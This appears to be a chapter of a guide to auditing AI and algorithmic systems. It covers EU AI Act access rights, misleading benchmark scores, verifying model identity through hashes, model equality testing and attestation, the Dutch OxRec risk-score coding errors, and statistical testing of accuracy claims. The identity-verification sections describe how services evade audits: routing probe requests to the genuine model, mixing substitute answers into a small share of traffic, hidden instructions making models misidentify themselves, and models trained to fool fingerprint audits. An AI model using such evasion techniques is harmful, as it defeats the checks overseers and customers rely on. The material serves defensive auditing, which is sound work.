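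Annex VII of the Act covers assessments by independent notified bodies. The provider must give these bodies full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. A notified body can get the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted the other reasonable ways of checking and made a reasoned request. This procedure mainly concerns biometric systems. Providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so no notified body would examine Tamarind.

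Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale, might get access. Article 74 entitles them to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and if checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Both kinds of body must keep what they learn confidential.

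Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so most companies that build on such models will probably have to do their own checking.

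### Two scores that belonged to other models

Two cases from 2025 show why an auditor shouldn't accept a product name as proof of identity.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Meta's announcement acknowledged that the score, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard, came from an "experimental chat version". The public could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that the experimental version was optimised for chat.

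In the other case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had solved even 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured about 10%. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have let the model do more computing per problem in its own test, or used a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch AI later found.

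Neither company seems to have made up its score. In Meta's case, an auditor could have found the discrepancy by reading the announcement closely. The o3 gap is harder to interpret because the model, the amount of computing and the problems may all have changed, and an auditor can't separate their effects with a single new score. The auditor should therefore ask for the exact version identifier, settings, computing allowed per question and test version for every figure in a model card.

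### Checking identity from the inside

An auditor with inside access can compare files. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one parameter in a model file produces a completely different hash. For Tamarind the check would go like this:

1. Use the version history to find the model file that the vendor tested for the card.
2. Calculate the hash of the archived copy.
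3. Have the vendor calculate the hash of the file on the live server while the auditor watches.
4. Compare the two, and repeat for the file converter, the settings and the language model's instructions.

An auditor can compare hashes of the tested and documented model files without the vendor handing over the model. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. If they don't, the auditor needs to find out why, because saving the same parameters in another format also changes the hash.

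The first step is usually the weakest, because unless somebody recorded the hash at the time of the test, the auditor has only the vendor's word that the archived file is the one the vendor tested. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend recording hashes or digital signatures at several points in the data supply chain, and the same practice would work for models. Confirming the match would be much easier if vendors printed the hash in their model cards.

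Signed builds help the auditor check the rest of the software. A build is the package that a developer produces from source code. The developer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the package came from the source code the auditor read. To check that, the auditor can rebuild the package from that code and compare hashes, if the build process gives identical results each time.

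A server may also store the right file but run a different one, so the auditor should trace a few live requests through the logs to see which file the server used.

### Comparing outputs from the outside

Without inside access, the auditor has to compare behaviour. This is fairly easy for a system like Tamarind's scoring model, which is supposed to give the same application the same score every time. The auditor needs a reference copy, perhaps one that the vendor archived, and submits the same applications to it and to the live system. If a random sample of 300 applications produces no differences, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such applications would score differently. (If 1% did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

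Language models are harder to identify, because they usually vary their answers to the same prompt. Many customers also reach them through other companies, which can save money by running a cheaper model under the same name. A less drastic way to save money is *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits and may slightly change its answers.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests for a particular model, at three of the services. Eleven failed an identity check based on characteristic patterns in the answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang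 and colleagues caution that a pattern matching another model is evidence of a swap but doesn't prove it.

Simple checks are poor at confirming which model a service is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models to identify themselves. The models could often name their family or developer, but they gave reliable technical details less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make them misidentify themselves. Programs trained to tell a model's writing from that of its quantised copy did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also close: Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy got 77.8%. Even with randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the answers from Cai and colleagues' own copies of two models, so a difference in wording doesn't prove that a service is running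 a different model.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers. Their test asks whether the answers from a service could plausibly have come from the reference model. It has five steps:

1. *Choose the prompts.* In the main experiments, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the text.
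2. *Collect two samples.* The auditor gets an average of ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings.
3. *Measure similarity.* For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token, a word or piece of a word.
4. *Calculate the distance.* The auditor averages the similarity within the reference sample, within the service's sample, and between the two samples. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

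   distance = (average within reference) + (average within service) − 2 × (average between them)

5. *Check it against chance.* The auditor draws two fresh samples from the reference model, calculates their distance, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed one is the p-value. If it falls below a limit set in advance, such as 1%, the auditor rejects the idea that the two sources are the same.

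Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be about zero. If only 3 of the 1,000 chance distances reach 6, the p-value is 0.003 and the service fails the test.

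In simulations, the test had a median *power* of 77.4% against quantisation and hidden watermarks, which means it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected about 75% of swaps.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost $1 or less. To be fair to the companies, the researchers passed an endpoint if it matched the model at either of two common levels of numerical precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, while all the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (Liang co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.)

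A failure shows that the answers differ, but not why. The cause could be a cheaper model, quantisation, or a mistake in the settings. A failure also doesn't show that the answers are worse, since distance from the original model was only moderately related to accuracy on coding problems. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different company's model.

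A pass is weaker evidence than the 77.4% suggests. When Cai and colleagues tried the test on smaller quantised models, its power stayed below 20%. With larger models, a provider could avoid detection by having the quantised copy answer only 20% of the requests, which left the test no better than chance. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, so in practice it is mostly limited to models whose parameters are public or whose developer offers an official service.

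### Newer tests and their blind spots

Later tests need fewer answers from the service and are better at catching mixtures of models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt. The auditor generates many answers to each prompt with a reference copy and ranks the service's answer among them by a numerical score. If the models are the same, high, middling and low ranks should be equally common across prompts. Sending each prompt once also looks more like ordinary use than asking the same question ten times.

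*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service runs the model it claims to by asking it to pick a number, letter or colour at random. Each model picks some answers more often than others, so the auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from the official service. With 16 models, this clearly distinguished honest services from those that had completely replaced the model, even with another from the same family. For the four models whose costs the paper estimates, an audit cost less than five cents, plus up to a dollar for a reusable reference sample. The method doesn't need the model's parameters, so it works on closed models too.

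Its main weakness is false alarms. Changes to the instructions, such as asking for lowercase answers, made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the audits, although the model was the same. This matters for Tamarind, whose vendor wraps the language model in its own instructions. A fair comparison would require sending those instructions to the official service too. A dishonest company could also learn to recognise requests for random numbers and pass only those to the real model.

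*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses mixtures by using the claimed model's parameters to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest companies choose different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still very unusual. It compares this count with what the real model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

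On 26 endpoints that served the model they claimed to serve, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a substitute model that answered one request in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to tolerate the same range of settings, neither detected substitution at this rate. Mei and colleagues were comparing their own method with tests they had adapted themselves, so someone else should repeat the comparison. The service charged less than $0.16 per audit, and the calculations took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

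The method rarely detected the previous release of one model when that release ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long answers. Even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests, the method caught it at most 7% of the time. An auditor of documentation would worry about this kind of swap, in which an old version runs under a new name.

All of these tests measure behaviour, which can be faked. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, fooled audits that look for a model's characteristic patterns. Passing a test of 200 or 300 requests is therefore evidence for the claimed identity only at the time of the test and for the kinds of request the auditor sent. If the system fails, the auditor has good reason to ask the vendor for hashes and logs.

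### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Some newer chips support attestation, which lets customers check what software is running on them. These chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that the server's owner can't secretly alter. When a model starts up there, the chip calculates a hash of the software and parameters and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one. Attestation would defeat the trick of running the real model only for auditors, because customers could check the software that handles their own requests.

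The sealed environment seems to slow the model only modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B under a heavy load, the service produced 943 tokens a second with the environment and 971 without it, about 3% fewer, though the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The greater obstacle is that providers have to adopt the environment. They need suitable chips, software that outsiders can inspect, and a published hash for each model. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the service provider.

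Cryptographic proofs would remove even that need for trust. The provider commits to a set of parameters and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those parameters produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters, but generating it takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Three years later, Cai and colleagues still considered the computing burden substantial for large language models.

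An auditor cannot use either technique to determine whether the model is accurate, what data it was trained on, or whether a recruiter reads the summaries it writes. The techniques can connect a model to its documentation only if the developer published the hash of the model it tested. In April 2025, attestation could have assured customers that they were using the released version of o3, but they would still have needed to ask which version had scored 25%.

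## Comparing the software with its published design

An auditor who has a system's code and its published formula can check the calculation line by line. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (the Inspectorate), which supervises the Dutch justice system, did this with OxRec, a score that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Dutch probation staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors and judges. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the report the Inspectorate published in February 2026, found that the software had never calculated the score as the developers intended.

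### How OxRec works

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. For each suspect or offender, a probation officer fills in 13 characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, current and past violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

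Each answer adds a number to the person's total or subtracts one. These numbers are the model's parameters. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The researchers estimated the parameters with Cox regression, a statistical method for predicting whether and when an event will happen. In the standard form of such a model, the total becomes a probability like this:

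risk = 1 − S^exp(total)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period, and exp(total) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the total. A higher total gives a higher risk.

The officer sees the chance of any new offence and the chance of a violent one, both within one year and within two years. The software also assigns a category. For general reoffending, below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

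### Following the formula into the code

The Inspectorate worked from January to October 2025. To check the calculation, it used:

- the published studies, which give the parameters and formulas
- the functional design, which describes what the software is supposed to do
- the source code
- the version history, which records changes to the code
- interviews with the service's IT staff

The studies and the code are enough to reveal a discrepancy. The functional design can help show whether the programmers misread their instructions or followed instructions that were already wrong, and the version history shows how long the error has been there. The Inspectorate found three defects, all of them present since 2018:

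- **Swapped formulas.** OxRec has one formula for people who have been detained and another for people who have not. The software used each for the wrong group, so it overestimated the risk of people who had not been detained and underestimated the risk of those who had.
- **Short detentions.** The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
- **The drug parameter.** For general reoffending, the published value for drug misuse is 0.571. The code contained 0.512, so the risk for people who misused drugs came out too low.

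For people with short detentions, two of these errors cancelled out. The software wrongly treated them as people who had not been detained, but because the two formulas were swapped, it still applied the formula for detainees. Repairing only the swap would therefore give this group the wrong formula. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the report. The ministry did not say whether the service also corrected the six-month rule at that time. An auditor should rerun the whole comparison after every repair, because a repair can remove an error that was cancelling out another.

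The wrong drug parameter looks trivial, but it can move someone across a boundary. Take a person whose risk of general reoffending would be 33% without a drug problem. In the standard formula above, adding 0.571 to the total raises the risk to about 51%, which is high. Adding 0.512 raises it to about 49%, which is medium. (This leaves out the adjustment that the developers made for the Netherlands.)

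The formula and its parameters were public, so the service could have found these errors by working out a few invented cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's results. The Inspectorate concluded that the service had too few software tests to catch the errors.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate how much the errors mattered, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the intended formulas and parameters and once as the probation service had implemented them. It then compared the results:

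| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because the two formulas that the software had swapped are more alike there.

About 21% of combinations therefore fell into a different category for general reoffending. This figure reflects both the three coding defects and the service's omission of two characteristics in the original OxRec, migration background and severe mental illness. But the ministry attributed the whole 21% to defects in the implementation. A third run, with the three coding defects but both characteristics included, would have separated the causes, but the Inspectorate reported no result from such a run.

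The 21% is also a share of simulated combinations, not of people. Each combination counts once, whether it describes a thousand of the service's clients or none. If the affected combinations are rare in practice, far fewer than 21% of real assessments were in the wrong category; if they are common, the share could be higher. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 21% by 43,500 and conclude that about 9,000 categories a year were wrong. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), came close to this mistake by stating that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations.

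The list of all input combinations can differ greatly from the population. Half of the combinations include a severe mental illness, but NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, puts the figure at no more than 3% in comparable groups of people. Three of the four options for detention length are six months or longer. If the list gives these options equal weight, three quarters of the combinations describe people detained for at least six months, whose estimated risk the swapped formulas lowered. The way the list was built may largely explain why the simulation found underestimates in 75% of combinations. Many of the service's real clients are suspects or people who were never detained, and the swap raised their estimates.

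Fazel thinks the Inspectorate exaggerated the effect. He told NL Times that in a simulation of 100,000 individuals, the average difference in predicted risk was only about 1%. That may well be right, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the Inspectorate's results for general reoffending, the typical error was about 5 points, but the average estimate was only about 2 points too low because the overestimates offset some of the underestimates. To compare the two simulations, an auditor would need to know whether Fazel's average let errors cancel out, which kind of reoffending it covered and how he chose the 100,000 profiles.

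If the service has kept the officers' answers, the best evidence would come from running the corrected software on them and counting how many people change category. This would measure the effect of the three coding defects on actual clients, but not the effect of the two characteristics that nobody entered.

The 78.8% in the table is the share of combinations that the software and the intended calculation put in the same category. It does not measure how accurately either one predicts reoffending.

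### Problems that correct code would not fix

OxRec's parameters come from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The probation service applied them to Dutch offenders in and out of prison, and to suspects who had not been convicted. Before adopting the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on 2011 and 2012 data from 15,401 Dutch people. OxRec substantially overestimated their risk, so the developers recalibrated it by lowering everyone's predictions in the same way. Recalibration corrects the average prediction but doesn't change the relative weights of the characteristics.

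Fazel rejects the statement that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because the developers revised the model for the Netherlands and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. He and the Inspectorate are describing different parts of the model. The developers fitted the overall level of risk to Dutch data, but the weights still come from the Swedish data.

The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch test. The Inspectorate classes 0.75 as "reasonable" and 0.68 as "limited". Both figures are for scores as the developers calculated them. The service never repeated the validation, so the 0.68 does not show how well the faulty software predicted reoffending between 2018 and 2026.

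Changed definitions may explain part of the drop. For 11 of the 13 characteristics, the Dutch definition differs from the one used to estimate the parameters. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. Someone who looks after her children full time therefore gets the parameter calculated for people in paid work. Correct code can still apply a parameter to people it wasn't estimated for, so an auditor can find such mismatches only by comparing the study's definitions with the instructions given to staff.

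The two omitted characteristics are harder to classify. The service left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly on ethnicity, and severe mental illness because the Dutch test had no data on it. The software then treated everyone as having 30.75% of a migration background, the proportion of migrants among the Swedish prisoners, and nobody as having a severe mental illness. This works for the average of a large group, but no individual has 30.75% of a migration background, so every estimate was at least slightly off. That is partly why the Inspectorate could say that OxRec had never produced a correct prediction. Many of these errors made no important difference, since an estimate of 35% that should have been 37%, for instance, is medium either way.

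Leaving out these characteristics departed from the original OxRec of 2016, but the Dutch validation study also left them out. An auditor has to decide which document is the specification before calling something a software error. Here it seems fairer to treat the omission as a poor design decision and keep the term "software defect" for the three mistakes in the code. The remedies also differ, since programmers can correct a parameter in minutes, while removing a characteristic properly means estimating all the parameters again. The service could have had this done during the Dutch validation or later with its own data, but it did not.

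The Inspectorate also objected to two remaining characteristics, neighbourhood score and income, because they can act as stand-ins for ethnicity. The Dutch human rights institute allows such variables only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions, which the service did not have. The service had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the estimated chances by only 0 to 2% on average, but the Inspectorate pointed out that this suggests the score adds little. The government has said the service will remove the variables only if further study shows that they discriminate without justification, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers.

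### How staff used the score

The Dutch government's algorithm register (algoritmes.overheid.nl) describes OxRec as one component of a structured professional judgement that a probation officer writes up in a report. According to training materials for staff, the score does not replace their own assessment, and they may depart from it if they give reasons.

Other training materials encouraged the opposite. In an internal podcast, staff heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also covered cases where an officer thinks the risk is medium but OxRec rates it low. If the percentage is a point or two below the boundary, the officer could adjust the professional judgement accordingly.

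The software's layout may have added to the pressure. Officers had to complete OxRec for every suspect or offender, and the program copied the percentage and category into the report automatically. It asked for the officer's final judgement straight after showing the score. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, where people stay close to the first number they see. Officers also could not see which answers had contributed most to the score, and the service had not explained OxRec well enough for them to recognise when it was unreliable.

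In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. This is limited evidence of over-reliance, because an officer working alone from the same facts would often reach the same category. The Inspectorate acknowledged that it could not tell what the officers would have decided without the score. If the program had required them to record a provisional judgement before seeing the score, an auditor could count how often they changed it.

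The other evidence is mixed. Five officers gave interviews, too few to represent the whole service. Officers said that OxRec carried as much weight as their own assessment, that they had to think and explain less when using it, and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to justify the assessment in full and could depart from the score. An earlier study by researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and a person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most. The researchers did not consider the score decisive overall, though it was the strongest factor in judging the risk of violence. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported a more general warning from Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University of Technology, that algorithms make it "very attractive not to think".

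The Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned OxRec's estimates, but it did not examine how much the estimates affected the probation service's advice or the sentences.

### Three tools with correct code

The Inspectorate also examined STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which estimate the risk that men suspected or convicted of sexual offences will reoffend. They are simpler than OxRec. An officer answers between seven and thirteen questions, each answer scores a whole number of points, and the total determines the risk category.

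The Inspectorate found no errors in the code for any of the tools. The one missing feature was the combined category that the manuals require when staff use more than one tool. Officers had to calculate it themselves, which made mistakes more likely.

There was much less evidence that the tools work in the Netherlands. Their developers used mainly North American data. Researchers had tested STATIC-99R on Dutch men, with an AUC of 0.74, but the data came from 1995 to 2002 and covered only prisoners and patients in institutions. They did not check its calibration, so it is unknown whether a Dutch man rated "high" has the risk that rating implies. The service's documents contained no Dutch validation of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007. An auditor who checked only the code would have passed all three tools without learning how accurately they predict risk.

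The labels can also mislead. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% on STATIC-99R, but at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. For the three sex-offence tools, the software shows officers only the label and the points, so an officer used to OxRec could easily overestimate the risk that "high" represents. Final judgements matched these tools in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec.

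Because the evidence differed, the Inspectorate found that the service was not using OxRec responsibly, but only that its use of the other three could not be shown to be responsible.

### The pause and what followed

The Inspectorate warned the probation organisations in July 2025. They began correcting the software, preparing the privacy assessments that data protection law requires, and setting up a programme to manage their algorithms better, but they did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 more times in those seven months, some of them while the formulas were still swapped. The government said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the service needed time to agree new working methods because so many officers relied on OxRec.

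Officers have continued to assess the risk of reoffending without the score. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, safeguards such as review by a second colleague replace it during the pause. The service wants to bring OxRec back, but only after checking the entire implementation. It did not pause the three sex-offence tools.

The government also argues that nobody can establish whether the errors changed the advice, because the advice rests on human judgement that can't be reconstructed afterwards. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out recalculating the scores. The government knows of no one who received a heavier sentence because of the errors, but this is weak reassurance, since nobody has traced the effect of the scores on individual sentences.

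The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December, so there is no public evidence yet that the corrected software matches the formula.

### The dispute over whether OxRec is AI

The Inspectorate classed OxRec as a high-risk AI system, which has until August 2030 to meet most of the requirements. The probation service had said that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the AI Act's definition covers systems that *may* adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional. The definition does require a system to infer how to produce its output, and OxRec met this requirement because its developers had derived its parameters from labelled examples, as in machine learning. The Inspectorate did not class the three sex-offence tools as AI because people had devised their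 scoring rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that a system need not keep learning to count as AI, but find the rest of the definition less clear. With Cox regression, people choose the variables and how they combine, and the algorithm estimates only the weights. That might count as ordinary statistics, but the same is true of naive Bayes, a common spam-filtering method that most people call machine learning. The European Commission favours a broad reading in its guidelines, but these are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

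Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools. The exception for rules made by people seems intended for simple operations such as sorting a database, and the sex-offence tools are also based on statistical research. A broad definition of AI could bring much everyday statistics under the AI Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's liberty, which the Act was partly written to regulate.

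The answer affects which documents an auditor can demand. It makes no difference to whether 0.512 should have been 0.571.

### Why large neural networks are different

The Inspectorate could make an exact comparison because OxRec's developers had published what the software should calculate. Each parameter has a known meaning and correct value, and there are few enough possible inputs to test them all.

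A large neural network, such as a language model, has no separate formula of this kind. As Bijlsma and colleagues explain, a neural network can learn that young suspects with many convictions form a distinct risk group without a researcher specifying that combination. No document contains the weight that combination should have. The network may have billions of parameters, and if one of them is 0.512, nobody can look up whether it should have been 0.571. An auditor can check that the file is the one the developer tested, for example by comparing hashes, but a matching file may still give wrong answers.

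Trying every input is also impossible. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

An auditor can still use the Inspectorate's method on the ordinary software around a neural network. For Tamarind, an auditor could check whether the code applies the threshold of 60, converts every page of a CV and sends each score to the right applicant. Swapped groups and mistyped settings are as possible in this code as they were in OxRec. To check the network's own outputs, the auditor has to collect cases with known answers and count the errors.

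## Testing documented performance figures

Suppose the council that screens applicants with Tamarind also uses a tool to sort residents' emails into "urgent" and "routine". The tool's model card lists its accuracy as 92%. An auditor can test that figure in three ways, and a tool that passes one may well fail another.

### Three tests of the same figure

The simplest check is to *rerun the developer's test* on the same emails, using the same version of the tool and the same settings. If the auditor also gets 92%, the developer probably ran the test it described and counted the results correctly. But a rerun repeats any flaw in the original data, so it is no evidence of how the tool handles other emails.

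The auditor can *test on fresh data of the same kind* to find out whether the result depended on those particular emails. If the developer used emails sent to three housing associations, the auditor would ask the same associations for later emails.

The council mainly wants to know how well the tool works on council emails, which requires a *test where the system is used*. Researchers call this external validation, which means measuring a model on data from a setting other than the one its developers used. This test is the most useful for a buyer but the hardest to interpret, because the emails, the residents and the staff's idea of "urgent" may all differ from the developer's at the same time.

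Workado's detector was much less accurate on non-academic writing than on research abstracts. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the students who built the detector kept their training texts out of the test data, so its 98.2% accuracy on abstracts was a fair result for new text of the same kind. On non-academic writing, the closest match to the marketing copy that Workado's customers submitted, its best accuracy was 74.5%.

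Nearly all of that drop came from missed AI texts. Sivesind and Winje reported that the detector caught 99.7% of AI-written abstracts but 53.2% of AI-written text outside academia. It correctly classified about 97% of human abstracts and an estimated 96% of other human writing. An auditor who tested the product only on human essays would have missed the problem.

The FTC also objected that Workado advertised the detector for text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on text from ChatGPT. A proper test would have needed samples from each program. The settlement requires Workado's evidence to be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). The analysis sets no minimum number of cases, so whoever designs the test has to decide how many are enough.

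### Choosing cases and finding the correct answers

The best test set is usually a random sample of everything the tool received over a set period, including items it failed to process. If the tool flags urgent emails, for example, an auditor who checks only the flagged ones will learn how many of them were urgent, but not how many urgent emails the tool missed.

Measuring performance on rare cases takes a large sample. If 3% of emails are urgent, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30 of them. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within five points, the auditor needs about 250 urgent emails, which means sampling more than 8,000 in total. Drawing separate random samples from the emails the system marked "urgent" and those it marked "routine", then weighting the results by the size of each group, can reduce the number needed. The "routine" sample still has to be large, because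 only a small share of those emails are urgent ones the system missed.

Somebody also has to decide the correct answer for each case. Two experienced staff members could label every email independently, with a third settling disagreements. None of them should see the tool's output first, since they might go along with it. The auditor should report how often the first two agreed, because the tool can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

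Mistakes in the answer key usually make a good tool look worse. Suppose the tool is 92% accurate, but the staff mislabel 5% of the emails at random. The tool will then agree with the key on about 88% of the emails: 0.92 × 0.95 where both are right, plus 0.08 × 0.05 where both are wrong in the same way. The auditor would measure a four-point shortfall caused entirely by the staff's labeling errors.

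When there are too many cases to label by hand, researchers often use computer rules instead. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, labelled 198,494 hospital visits this way and checked the rules by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. The check was sensible, but the sample was so small that even if all 35 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as 8%.

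### Cases the model saw in training

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. The easiest safeguard is to test it on cases that arose after the developer stopped collecting that data. Dutta and colleagues trained their hospital's version of the model on visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024, with no overlap between the two groups. It also matters that the training and test records come from different people. If a resident writes every month about the same broken street light, a tool trained on her March email has an unfair advantage with her April one.

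Language models are harder to test fairly, because their developers train them on huge amounts of web text that can include published test questions. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for copies, but the search could miss a paraphrase or translation. Without access, the auditor can write new questions, keep them private and compare the results with those on the published test. A model that gets 92% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones has probably memorised some answers, unless the new questions are harder. An older model, trained before the test came out, can help check whether they are. If it does equally well on both sets, they are probably about equally difficult.

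Once an auditor sends private test questions to a vendor's server, the vendor could keep them, so the next audit should use new ones.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the auditor tests the email tool on 100 of the council's emails and it sorts 88 correctly. That is four points below the 92% reported in the model card, but a different 100 emails might have given 91 or 85. A 95% confidence interval shows whether chance could explain the gap.

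For small tests, the Wilson score method is a good way to calculate the interval. *CogniLoad* (2025), which presents a reasoning test for language models, gives the formula. If p is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 88 correct out of 100, the interval is (0.899 ± 0.067) / 1.038, or about 80% to 93%. This includes the card's 92%, so the auditor can't reject the claim. If the auditor tests 400 emails and again finds 88% correct, the interval narrows to about 84% to 91%, which excludes 92% and is grounds for rejecting the claim.

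| Emails tested | Interval if 88% are correct | Does 92% survive? | Chance of contradicting 92% if the true accuracy is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% to 93% | Yes | About 1 in 3 |
| 400 | 84% to 91% | No | About 4 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 86% to 90% | No | About 99 in 100 |

The last column shows why an auditor should settle the number of cases before starting. With 100 emails, an auditor will usually fail to contradict a card that overstates accuracy by four points. A vendor could then advertise that its tool had passed an audit, even though the audit had too few cases to reliably detect the overstatement.

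This calculation allows no tolerance below the claimed 92%. If the auditor and the council had agreed on a tolerance of three points, as in the Tamarind example, the threshold would be 89%, and an interval of 84% to 91% would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

The card's figure may need an interval too. If the developer got 92% from only 250 emails, the interval is 88% to 95%, and chance alone could produce the gap between that result and the auditor's 88% on 400 emails. The auditor could still fairly tell the council not to expect 92%, because the developer had too little evidence to promise it.

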